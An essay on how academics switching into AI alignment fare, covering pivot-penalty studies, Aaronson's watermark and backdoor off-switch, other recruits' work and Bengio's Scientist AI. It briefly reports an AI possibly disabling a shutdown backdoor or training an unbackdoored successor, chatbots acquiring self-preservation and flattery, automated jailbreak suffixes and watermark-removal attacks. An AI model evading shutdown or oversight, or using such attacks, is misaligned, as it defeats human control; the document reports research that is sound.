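Some research seems to find gains rather than losses. According to Briefly's *What's the best way to change research fields?*, a digest of a careers article in *Nature*, a 2025 study of 1.4 million scientists linked changing topic with innovation. It also reports that late-career researchers benefit from changing topic, but the passage it quotes from the article attributes that result to a different study, from 2019. The description matches *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2018), which a journal published in 2019.

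Zeng and colleagues studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. They sorted each physicist's papers into topics, much as Tripodi and colleagues did, and counted how often consecutive papers belonged to different topics. The most productive 10% of physicists switched topics less often than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more often after that. But the physicists with the most citations per paper switched less often than average at every stage.

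Late in a career, switching between topics is therefore only correlated with publishing more papers. A professor with a large group may publish a lot because the group works on several topics at once, and the papers will then alternate between topics even if nobody has entered a new field. This explanation is more plausible because Tripodi and colleagues found that professors usually add topics without dropping the old ones. Zeng and colleagues' results don't contradict the pivot penalty, which concerns the impact of each paper and depends on how far its author has moved.

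How far a researcher moves seems to matter. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) draws on tens of millions of papers in biomedicine, physics and chemistry, and groups scientists by how often they change topic and how far they move. According to *Switch more with shorter moves*, a summary of the research, those who moved often but only to nearby topics did notably better later in their careers. A machine-learning researcher who gradually takes on safety questions would fit this description much better than a physicist who switches to safety all at once.

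*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) presents a stronger challenge to the pivot penalty. It finds that AI researchers who stuck closely to their earlier work during the rise of deep learning had a "rigidity penalty", and that impact per author kept rising as the overlap with earlier work fell. Both results can be right, because Hill and colleagues averaged over decades of ordinary research, in which experience usually keeps its value, while deep learning made some of what AI researchers knew less useful. Professors whose subject is losing ground to AI may therefore give up less by moving than the average penalty suggests.

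Outside criticism of Hill and colleagues' work is limited. Kao and Reinstein organised one evaluation of an earlier version for The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research papers (*Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, 2025). The reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the method, but thought the paper had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also asked whether the results depended on the timing of rewards or on the use of journals to measure distance (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025).

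The supplement to the published paper partly addresses the last two concerns. The penalty is similar whether one counts citations over two, five or ten years, and it remains when one measures distance by 154 fields of research instead of by journal. The benefits of pivoting are harder to assess, because if a scientist opens up a subject and other people do the best work in it, most of the citations will go to them.

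### Prizewinners and the fields they enter

Eminent scientists might be an exception to these averages, since a famous newcomer gets attention that others don't. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) offers some evidence on how their output changes. It compares winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, with similarly accomplished contenders. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, after which the winners published less. Borjas and Doran found that the winners had begun to study unfamiliar topics at the expense of writing papers.

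Fields medallists are no older than about 40 when they win, so old age doesn't explain the result. A top prize seems to let people explore, which is slow. Late-career recruits with a top prize have the same freedom but less time to master a new subject. It is unclear how far the result applies to scientists who run laboratories, because their students and postdocs can keep producing papers while the professor learns.

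A famous scientist can also affect whether other people enter a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. Their collaborators published less in those fields after the death, which fits the losses among coauthors in Azoulay's earlier research. But scientists who had never worked with the deceased published more, and their additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader is alive.

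Outsiders also enter fields whose leaders are alive, so a leader's death isn't the only way a field renews itself. Still, the study suggests that newcomers can do excellent work when they get an opening, and that the pivot penalty may partly reflect barriers set up by established researchers. Alignment has had less time than most of the life sciences to develop them. Recruiting eminent scientists could create some if younger researchers start to defer to them, though the study can't show whether this would happen in a field that famous people join late.

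### How far alignment is from other fields

No one seems to have measured pivot sizes for alignment recruits. To show how much pivot size could matter, the table uses rough guesses for three professors who each write a first paper on alignment. The hit rates come from a straight line that Hill and colleagues fitted to about 1.3 million papers from 2010.

| Recruit's field | Assumed pivot size | Expected hit rate |
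|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.2 | 7.7% |
| Computational complexity theory | 0.6 | 4.9% |
| Physics | 0.9 | 2.9% |

The gaps between the rows would be only a little over half as large if they reflected the within-person effect. The pivot sizes are also unreliable for computer scientists, because much of computing appears in conference proceedings and databases treat each year's proceedings as a new journal. A professor who cites the same conference every year can therefore seem to be changing subject. Three small areas of computing, including distributed computing, show no penalty, though the larger ones do.

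The size of a recruit's pivot depends on the problem they choose as well as the field they come from. A complexity theorist who studies whether a weak system can check a stronger one can keep citing complexity theory, as Aaronson could after moving from quantum computing. A machine-learning professor who takes up the regulation of AI companies might make a larger pivot, despite starting closer to alignment.

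The move is larger for physicists, but help from people in the new field can make it easier. Physics Today (2024) describes how the particle physicist Larry Abbott arrived in neuroscience with no grants, no students and no reputation. Eve Marder, an established neuroscientist, mentored and published with him, which gave him credibility. The US Department of Energy, which had funded his physics, tolerated the change until he won a neuroscience grant. Dashun Wang, one of the leaders of the pivot-penalty research, told Physics World that institutions should pair newcomers with established scholars and give them protected time.

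Weaker evidence from PhD admissions supports the same idea. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the target discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage faced by applicants from other disciplines. For a funder, a physicist who already has an alignment researcher to work with is probably a better prospect than an equally talented one who would start alone.

The penalty also depends on a scientist having earlier work to depart from. New PhD students whose first papers are about alignment have none, so their professor's change of field harms them less than it harms the professor, as long as the professor can still choose good problems for them. Recruits who lead a research group therefore have another advantage, whatever their age.

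### Whether outsiders can find the right problems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about alignment, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that funders can't simply pay geniuses from other fields millions of dollars each and expect great work on alignment. He said these geniuses had earned their reputations in fields where good results can be recognized quickly. In alignment, he thought, they probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties lie or be able to tell good work from bad, and the funders couldn't tell either. He made a partial exception for very talented people who are genuinely interested and have done the reading, especially if they are in their twenties.

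John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is similarly pessimistic about the field but more hopeful about recruitment. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he argued that most researchers had drifted towards problems where progress was easy, whether or not solving them would help. In his view, newcomers who tried the hard problems got stuck and moved to easier ones. He therefore wanted to recruit people with stronger technical backgrounds, for example in physics, who might be able to keep going.

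The pivot penalty counts somewhat against Wentworth's proposal, since physicists are among the recruits who would have to move furthest from their field. But he wants them for their general ability to work on hard problems, and the penalty is an average over all kinds of work. If alignment's hardest problems are more like theoretical physics than machine learning, a measure based on journals will overstate how far physicists would have to move.

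The evidence for Yudkowsky's exception for people in their twenties is mixed. The pivot penalty applies to young researchers too, and PhD students who change discipline have worse results than those who don't. However, he also asked for interest in the subject and knowledge of it, which most people who change field may lack at first. The evidence that beginners bring new ideas is better. Baten (2025) found that teams with a higher proportion of first-time authors tend to write more disruptive papers. A paper counts as disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the work it built on, which suggests that it has replaced that work.

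Established scientists seem to become less disruptive with age. An analysis of more than 12.5 million scientists, covered in Chemistry World's *Scientists produce more novel but less disruptive work as they age*, found that older researchers combine existing ideas in more unusual ways but are less likely to displace those ideas. Lingfei Wu, one of its authors, attributes the decline to scientists building on their own past work. A scientist who moves to alignment has to abandon some of that work, so the decline may not apply to them. Most scientists in the analysis probably never made such a move.

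### Whether citations measure progress in alignment

Citations are a doubtful measure for a young field, though they are convenient for studies of millions of papers. A paper counts as a hit if it is cited much more than others in its field, and databases will usually file an alignment paper under AI or machine learning. It is then compared with papers on popular commercial methods, which have far more potential readers. Research posted on blogs and forums mostly isn't counted, and Hill and colleagues left out papers with fewer than five references.

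Popularity within alignment may be misleading too. If Wentworth is right that most researchers work on the easier problems, they will mostly cite each other, and a useful paper on a harder problem might have few readers for years. An outsider who joined them on the easier problems would then seem to have adapted well. Worse, Yudkowsky's argument implies that the people citing papers often can't judge which work is good.

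The penalty also appears in measures that have little to do with other academics' opinions. Hill and colleagues found that patents are less likely to cite papers with large pivots. A company's share price also rises less when the company receives a patent that is far from its inventors' earlier work. These results suggest that people who move a long way produce less useful work on average, at least at first.

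The results can't show whether or when a recruit catches up with specialists, because pivot size compares a paper only with the researcher's previous three years of work. After three years of writing only about alignment, a recruit's new papers would count as small pivots, even if the recruit still knew less than the specialists.

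## What mid-career recruits have produced

Scott Aaronson had a working prototype of a safety tool five months after he switched from quantum computing to AI. Other mid-career recruits have also produced a first result within about a year, usually by choosing a problem that suited their existing skills. That is more than the pivot penalty, an average over millions of papers, would suggest. But Aaronson took more than three years to publish a paper on a central question in alignment. Also, most of the recruits outsiders can study are people whose moves went well.

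### Aaronson's route into alignment

In a 2023 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, Aaronson explained why he had avoided alignment for so long. In his view, a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or experiments, because researchers need something outside themselves to show when an idea is wrong. Quantum computing had such a theory decades before the machines existed. He thought alignment had neither theory nor experiments until systems such as GPT-3 made experiments possible.

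Aaronson's former student Paul Christiano had meanwhile made the subject more inviting to a complexity theorist. At MIT, Christiano's course project had grown into a paper with Aaronson on quantum money, a scheme for banknotes that the laws of physics would make impossible to forge. Christiano then did a PhD at Berkeley under Umesh Vazirani, who had also advised Aaronson, and worked part-time on AI safety. He later helped start OpenAI's safety group and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Aaronson gives him much of the credit for bringing complexity theory into alignment, for example through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a human judges.

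Aaronson planned to spend one year at OpenAI and stayed for two, working mostly from home in Texas. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, from November 2022, he described looking for projects that addressed a real safety worry, that theoretical computer science could contribute to, and whose results OpenAI could use in a current system. He had feared that no project would meet all three conditions.

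In weekly calls with Aaronson, Ilya Sutskever, one of his managers, encouraged his concrete projects but said he really wanted the mathematical definition of goodness. Aaronson replied that he would keep thinking about it, and worked on the smaller problem of how to tell whether a piece of text came from GPT.

### How the watermark works

A language model writes text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's watermark leaves the probabilities unchanged and replaces the random pick with one that only looks random.

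The software uses a pseudorandom function, which turns an input and a secret key into a number between 0 and 1. The same input always gives the same number, but nobody without the key can feasibly tell the numbers from random ones. For each candidate token, the input is that candidate together with the four tokens before it. If the candidate has probability p and the function returns r, the software picks the candidate with the largest value of

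r^(1/p)

Suppose a sentence begins "She walked to the" and the model considers three words:

| Candidate | Probability p | Pseudorandom number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| shop | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| park | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| station | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The software writes "park". The less likely a word is, the closer its r must be to 1 for it to win.

To a reader without the key, each word still appears with exactly the probability that the model gave it. If r is uniformly random, the chance that r^(1/p) is at most x is x^p. The probabilities of all the candidates add up to 1, so the chance that every other candidate falls below x is x^(1−p). The chance that a candidate with probability p wins is therefore

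∫₀¹ p·x^(p−1) · x^(1−p) dx = ∫₀¹ p dx = p

This surprised some of the people Aaronson explained it to, because they expected a watermark to make the text at least slightly worse. *Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)*, a university lecture (Wang, 2025), covers a rival method that does change the probabilities. This method, the green-red watermark, secretly sorts tokens into two groups and makes the green ones more likely than the model alone would make them.

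Someone who has the key can detect Aaronson's watermark from the text alone, without the prompt or the model's probabilities. The detector recalculates r for each token and adds up

ln(1/(1−r))

In ordinary text r is effectively random, and the score averages 1 per token. Watermarked text scores higher because the rule favours tokens with a large r. The size of the increase depends on how many next words are likely. The average is 1.5 when two words are equally likely and about 2.9 when ten are. It stays at 1 when only one word is possible, so a list of the first 200 prime numbers can carry almost no watermark.

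Aaronson told Filan that the number of tokens the detector needs grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) × log(1/α)

Here α is the acceptable chance of error and δ is the average entropy per token, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Lowering α takes relatively few extra tokens, but detecting a watermark in predictable text takes many more. If every token were an even choice between two words, about 170 tokens would be enough to keep the chance of either kind of mistake near 1 in 1,000. If only one token in four offered that choice, the detector would need about 2,500. Both figures treat the total score as normally distributed. In OpenAI's tests of the prototype, a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough.

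The watermark survives light editing, since changing a few words leaves most five-token sequences as they were. But a student can remove it by asking for an essay in French and putting it through Google Translate, or by having a different model paraphrase it. If OpenAI published the key, anyone could check a text, but a cheat could keep editing until the detector found nothing, and a prankster could watermark offensive text to make it look like GPT's. The basic scheme also always gives the same answer to the same prompt, unless the software mixes in true randomness.

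### Why OpenAI didn't release it

An OpenAI engineer, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, built the prototype, and in November 2022 Aaronson hoped that the company would include it in future versions of GPT, but it never did. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the project had been ready for about a year after long internal debate. One person told the newspaper, "It's just a matter of pressing a button," in a passage quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*.

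The company seems to have worried mainly about its customers. A survey it commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal's report, quoted in Willison's (2024) blog post *4th August 2024*. But 69% of ChatGPT users thought a detector would be unreliable and likely to cause false accusations, and about 30% said they would give up ChatGPT if it used one, according to the Journal's figures in Digital Trends. OpenAI had already released a different detector in January 2023, which tried to recognise AI text by its style rather than by a watermark. It caught only 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and the company withdrew it within the year.

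Google was more willing, and in October 2024 it published a method for watermarking text from models such as Gemini (Axios, *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism*, 2025). In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson called the scheme, part of a system named SynthID, "extremely similar" to his own. Both hide the signal in the random choice of tokens, but Google's method puts candidate tokens through a knockout tournament with several keyed functions, while his selects a token in a single step. The resemblance doesn't prove that Google took the idea from him. He also complains that Google has given too few people access to its detector, so most professors still can't use it to check an essay.

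Other academics have taken up the idea more freely. In a 2025 course at UC San Diego, students had to implement Aaronson's watermarking scheme on DNA sequences, and about half the groups got it right. The organisers of a watermarking workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, invited him to speak, as ICLR's *Scott Aaronson* (2025) records. Aaronson says that several theorists, including his former undergraduate Sam Gunn and his friend Boaz Barak, have since gone well beyond his work.

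It is uncertain how much of this work would have happened without Aaronson. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published their green-red watermark in January 2023, about two months after his lecture, so other people were close to the general idea. His main addition was a watermark that leaves each token's probability unchanged. Someone else would probably have found that, perhaps a year or so later.

Whether watermarking is alignment research at all is also debatable. Some of Aaronson's colleagues in the field have told him that they care about a superintelligence wiping out humanity, not about term papers. He answers that watermarking raises the general question of whether an AI's outputs can always carry a recognisable stamp. This is a fair defence of the topic, but a watermark mainly helps to catch people who misuse a model, and it doesn't make the model do what people intend.

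Aaronson's other projects at OpenAI were closer to alignment and got less far. He used the computer game Minesweeper to model how a system could learn when a wrong query might be fatal, but didn't mention this among the problems he discussed in 2025. He also proposed a cryptographic off switch. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued in 2022 that someone who trains certain simple neural networks can plant a backdoor, a secret input that triggers strange behaviour, and that nobody else can feasibly find it. Aaronson suggested planting one that would shut down a dangerous AI.

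Aaronson has since described serious problems with the off switch. Gunn and two colleagues found technical faults in the 2022 argument. More fundamentally, an AI might disable a backdoor without finding it, either by blocking any output that looked like obedience to a shutdown command or by training a successor with the same goals and no backdoor. Judged strictly as alignment research, Aaronson's two years at OpenAI yielded little that anyone could use.

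### Aaronson's group in Texas

By the time Aaronson's leave ended in 2024, both people who had recruited him had resigned and OpenAI was splitting up their team. Because he had tenure, he still had a university job. He wrote that he would return to it, turn part of his work towards AI safety, and look for students and grants.

In 2025, Aaronson received a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety since renamed Coefficient Giving, to build a group of students and postdocs at Texas over three years. When he announced it in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, two PhD students and several undergraduates were already working with him on alignment. He wanted the group to be a sort of consulting shop where alignment researchers could bring theoretical problems.

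One of its early papers, *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025), came from an undergraduate and took up a question from Christiano's old organisation, ARC. The conjecture is that when a circuit has a property that almost no random circuit would have by chance, there is always a reason, and it is short enough to check quickly. More exactly, a fast checking program should exist that accepts some explanation for every circuit with the property, but accepts none for 99% of random circuits.

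The conjecture implies that rare behaviour leaves traces researchers could hope to find inside a system. If it is false, circuits that behave in rare ways for no discoverable reason may be common, and some could exist inside AI models. Aaronson is sceptical of the conjecture but likes that it has an answer.

ARC had stated it for a kind of logic circuit that doesn't look much like an AI model. To ask the same question about neural networks, Dunbar and Aaronson needed random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. In many random networks, the outputs instead become more alike with each layer. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that, in networks much wider than they are deep, outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function, the simple formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed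 inputs.

The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails the test because its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.5 in the first layer of a very wide ReLU network, Dunbar and Aaronson's formula gives correlations of 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 in the next three layers. Subtracting 0.40 from the function changes these to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29.

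The theorem doesn't settle the conjecture, and it concerns random networks rather than the trained ones people use. But it lets researchers ask ARC's question about something closer to a real AI model. It is also much more central to alignment than the watermark, and it appeared 40 months after Aaronson's move.

Aaronson is modest about the results so far. He said in the 2025 talk that he still had no "systematic answer" to what theorists can do for alignment, and offered a collection of separate problems instead. He thinks nearly all recent progress has come from trying things out, and worries that methods with no theory behind them will fail when an AI is much more capable. When a reader of his blog asked why theory should matter, he said it had been central to earlier advances such as modern cryptography. He added that, since he isn't much of a software engineer, his main alternatives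 to theory would be moral philosophy and political advocacy.

Aaronson's comparative advantage may also be changing. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he describes hundreds of AI-written mathematical results that OpenAI had just released, including an apparent solution to a problem that he and a colleague posed in 2007. If AI systems can prove precisely stated conjectures, a theorist's most useful contribution to alignment could be to turn vague worries into conjectures worth proving. Both ARC's question and the paper by Dunbar and Aaronson are partly work of this kind.

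He has not given up quantum computing, and in 2025 he was also applying for grants to continue it.

### Six other academics

Boaz Barak took a similar path and reached a discouraging result about watermarks. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Barak and colleagues described an attacker who repeatedly makes small changes to a watermarked text, keeping only those that preserve its quality, until the watermark is gone. They proved that no scheme can withstand this attack if the attacker can make such changes and judge quality. This largely answers Aaronson's question of whether a watermark could survive paraphrasing.

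Barak published this two months before he joined OpenAI in January 2024. Eleven months after joining, he and fourteen others published *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for training a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. OpenAI used the method in its reasoning models, so his work there, unlike Aaronson's, reached users. But Barak's own contribution is much harder to judge, since a large company team might well have developed the method without him.

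Of the mid-career recruits, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, came from the work closest to alignment. He had spent years studying how small, deliberate changes to an input can make a neural network fail. In July 2023, 13 years after Kolter's PhD, Zou, Kolter and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used an automatic search to find strings of apparent gibberish that, when added to a harmful request, made a model comply. Strings found on openly available models also worked on commercial ones, including ChatGPT. Other researchers have since used the attack widely to test defences.

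Kolter didn't have to leave his university or redirect his students, because his old subject had become part of AI safety. He is therefore a doubtful example of conversion, but his case shows what an existing research group can do. In 2024 he also moved into governance, joining OpenAI's board and chairing its safety committee while keeping his professorship and his research.

Sam Bowman of New York University (NYU) falls just short of the mid-career range, but his group also changed subject. He went to Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, in 2022, six years after his PhD. *GPQA* (2023), by Rein, Bowman and colleagues, contains 448 science questions that experts can answer but other skilled people mostly can't, even with unrestricted web access. The questions were meant to help researchers study how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do, but AI companies adopted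 them mainly as a general measure of how capable their models were.

David Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor at the University of Toronto, spent an extended sabbatical at Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, about nine years after his PhD. While there, he worked on *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (Benton and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for whether a model could secretly mislead the people who use or oversee it. After returning to Toronto, he became more interested in AI's effects on society as a whole. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Duvenaud and colleagues argued that people could lose control of their economies and governments simply because AI replaces them in most roles, without any system seizing power.

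Daniel Murfet made the biggest commitment, giving up a tenured post in mathematics at the University of Melbourne to join Timaeus, a nonprofit that works on singular learning theory. The theory uses the geometry of a network's possible settings to explain how it learns, so Murfet's background in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations, was useful. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which he wrote with Lau and other colleagues before he left Melbourne, uses that geometry to estimate how complex a trained network is. Researchers can track the estimate during training to look for moments when a network's internal structure changes.

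In June 2026, Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to form Sequent, a nonprofit that aims to give people more confidence in the safety of superintelligent AI, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 461*. It is not yet known whether the theory will help align a real system.

David Krueger is the clearest advocate of the six, but he isn't really a convert. He was already worried about human extinction when he became a professor at Cambridge in 2021, so he had no earlier field to leave. His students published technical work on alignment, including an early demonstration that a trained system can competently pursue the wrong goal in a new setting. Krueger also initiated the 2023 Statement on AI Risk and later founded Evitable, a nonprofit that tries to rouse the public about the danger. He did this while still early in his career, so advocates don't need to be famous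 or near retirement.

### Leaves, grants and resignations

The terms on which professors move affect how much alignment work they and their students do. A leave of absence is safest for the professor because the university keeps the post open, but the students stay behind. If Aaronson kept 30% of his time for his Texas group throughout his leave, as he had planned for the first year, he did 1.4 years of alignment work and his students did hardly any.

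A leave at a company can still be worth more than those hours suggest. Aaronson had an engineer to build his prototype and access to models that outsiders couldn't study. In return, he accepted confidentiality and let the company decide what to do with the result. Barak has a continuing job at OpenAI alongside his Harvard chair. He gets the same advantages and doesn't have to choose between them at the end of a leave, but he has to divide his attention for as long as he holds both positions.

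With a grant, a professor can move their group to alignment without leaving the university, but they still have to teach, sit on committees and supervise students on older projects. Suppose a grant pays for two PhD students and 30% of the professor's time for three years. Alignment then gets 6.9 years of work, 0.9 from the professor and six from the students. A professor who resigned to work on alignment would provide three years of work in the same period, but all of it would come from an experienced researcher, whereas new PhD students spend much of their first year or two learning.

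The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and funds safety research, has tried to offer grants of this kind on a larger scale. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with other governments, companies and philanthropic funders. The project started with more than £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million, along with computing power, to researchers who could stay at their universities. Its research questions cover fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, so that researchers in those fields can look for problems close to their current work. If the pivot penalty applies to alignment, choosing such problems is a sensible way to reduce it.

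Grants as large as £1 million can pay for several students or postdocs, so part of a research group can move to alignment, rather than only its leader working on it in spare time. But a professor can also take the money for work that was going to happen anyway and describe it as alignment, so the funder needs people who can tell useful problems from relabelled ones. It is too early to judge the project by its results.

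In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, the institute's departing chief scientist, invited experienced research directors to succeed him. He once believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, but he now calls this a bad take. Some work does require a company's full access to its models, but he thinks company safety teams tend to choose from a narrow range of strategies, and that independent groups could try others. His argument favours grants and nonprofits over taking leave to work at a company, at least for recruits whose work doesn't depend on the newest models.

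A researcher who resigns can give alignment all of their time, but resignation is the hardest option to reverse. It also ends the academic group, though some of its members can continue the work. Some of Murfet's former Melbourne students were coauthors on the research that Timaeus pursued, and a nonprofit can hire such people directly. But a nonprofit can't easily replace the steady arrival of new students, whom a university department recruits and partly pays for.

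Teams outside universities can also break up quickly. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year, and researchers have already left the UK institute's alignment team to form Sequent. A professor who took leave instead of resigning has a permanent job to return to when this happens.

### How quickly results came, and who is missing

The table compares the six recruits who moved into alignment from another subject. The lags are approximate because few of the moves have a clear starting date.

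| Recruit | Years since PhD | Old field | Form of the move | First main result | Lag | Did the group move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | 18 | quantum computing | two-year leave, then a grant | watermark prototype | 5 months | partly, after the leave |
| Barak | 19 or 20 | cryptography and complexity theory | grant, then a second post | limits of watermarking | about 9 months | partly |
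| Kolter | 13 | robustness of machine learning | stayed in post | automatic attack on chatbots | no clear start | yes |
| Bowman | 6 | language processing | leave | tests for supervising AI | about a year | yes |
| Duvenaud | 9 | machine learning | leave | tests for sabotage | a year or more | mostly not |
| Murfet | about 15 | algebraic geometry | resignation, after work in post | measure of network complexity | unclear | some former students |

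The distance between a recruit's old field and alignment doesn't obviously predict how long the first result takes. Aaronson came from further away than Duvenaud and had a result sooner, because he picked a problem he could treat as cryptography without having to understand what happens inside a language model. He told Filan that he could put GPT in a cryptographic box and prove things about the box. Barak brought similar tools, and Murfet found a part of machine learning where geometry was already useful, so all three changed topics while largely keeping their methods.

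Short lags can therefore be misleading, because a recruit gets a quick result by looking for a problem that fits their skills, and that problem may not be among those that matter most for alignment. Aaronson's lag was 5 months if one counts any safety tool, including his watermark, or 40 months if one counts only work on how to understand and control an AI, such as the paper on ARC's question. A funder who expected every professor to produce a useful alignment result within a year of being hired would probably be disappointed.

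How much recruits produce seems to depend more on the group they work with than on how they made the move. Kolter and Bowman had students who could start on safety problems at once, and those students did much of the work. Aaronson had few collaborators on alignment until he returned to Texas. In companies, recruits join large teams, and readers usually can't tell from an author list what one person contributed.

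These recruits are also far from typical professors. Aaronson had won the 2020 ACM Prize in Computing, a major award for early to mid-career researchers (UT Austin, *Scott Aaronson*). OpenAI's researchers also read his blog. OpenAI and Anthropic approached or accepted people whose skills already looked useful. A less famous professor of, say, database theory would get no such invitation and would have to find a problem, a funder and collaborators without a company's help.

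The table omits professors who tried alignment and gave up. If there were five of them for every one who succeeded, the table would look the same, but the average return on recruiting professors would be a sixth of what it suggests.

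## What eminent late-career recruits have produced

Yoshua Bengio turned to AI risk at 59. Three years later he was the lead author of a mathematical safety argument for a new kind of AI system. By then, Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to the nonprofit he founded to build it. Stuart Russell helped develop a theory of machines that are uncertain what people want, and started a Berkeley centre that has trained many alignment researchers. Geoffrey Hinton has suggested ways to make AI safe but hasn't turned them into research. Late-career scientists can do technical work on alignment, although Bengio's largest project is still mostly theory.

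### Bengio's move into safety research

Bengio knew the arguments about AI risk long before he acted on them. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said he had been exposed to them for more than a decade, partly through David Krueger, one of his students. He says he paid little attention because he was trying to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work. After ChatGPT came out, he talked to people who thought everything would be fine, but they didn't convince him.

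Bengio then looked for a solution close to what he already knew. His group in Montreal had spent several years training neural networks to approximate Bayesian inference, the mathematics of updating probabilities as evidence comes in. In August 2024, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues applied this to safety in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They proposed a guardrail that searches many theories of how the world works for one that fits the data reasonably well but predicts harm from a planned action, and blocks the action if the predicted harm is too great. The paper appeared about a year and a half after Bengio's conversion. Aaronson produced his watermark in less time, but took more than twice as long to publish on a central question in alignment.

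Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The backers included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences, which also supports Russell. By April 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. The commitment from Canada and Germany followed in September. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reports that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada. Few mid-career professors could raise that much money for one idea, and the UK's Alignment Project started with roughly a tenth as much.

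### How Scientist AI would work

Companies train chatbots to imitate human writing and then reward them for answers that people like. Bengio thinks a chatbot can pick up human drives such as self-preservation from the writing, and learn to flatter or mislead from the rewards. His alternative, Scientist AI, centers on a neural network called the Predictor, which would estimate how likely a statement is to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train the Predictor so that it is unlikely to develop goals of its own.

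Software would first separate claims from facts in the training data. If someone wrote on a website that the Earth is flat, the software would record only that they wrote it. It would record as facts only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven results.

To see why the distinction matters, suppose a medical claim has a 20% chance of being true before anyone looks at the evidence. A website would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Once the website has made the claim, the chance that it is true rises to

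(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

A second, independent website with the same record would raise the chance to 69%, but one that had copied the first would leave it at 43%. A system that imitates text would instead become more likely to repeat the claim.

Most writing consists of claims, so the data would rarely show whether an everyday statement was true. Training must therefore always include "X is true" among the possible explanations for why someone claimed X, and the Predictor has to give it a probability that fits the rest of the data. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work because one fact can explain what many people say, but they present it as an assumption that still needs testing.

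Training would also never reward the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. If it forecast that a bank would fail, customers might read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank's collapse would make the forecast look accurate. If LawZero rewarded that accuracy, the Predictor could learn to make forecasts that cause the events they predict. To prevent this, each Predictor would learn from a fixed set of data, and LawZero couldn't choose between versions by checking how their forecasts turned out after release. The bank's collapse could still go into a later Predictor's training data as an ordinary event.

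The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers. In the bank's case, forecasts of failure and survival might each come true if published. Separate software would choose between them using rules that people can inspect, such as picking the less harmful one.

The same software would act as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it would use the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase reached a set threshold, the software would withhold the answer. It could check the planned actions of another company's AI in the same way. LawZero's immediate goal is to attach such a tool to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

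### What the safety argument requires

Training starts from random settings, so it could produce many different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than an acceptable amount. They prove that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of untrained Predictors with about the same loss. Loss measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal Bayesian ones. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors. If one untrained Predictor in a million were dangerous at every level of loss, and training multiplied that share by at most 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most 1 in 10,000.

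The proof takes only a few lines. Showing that C and R are small is the hard part, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

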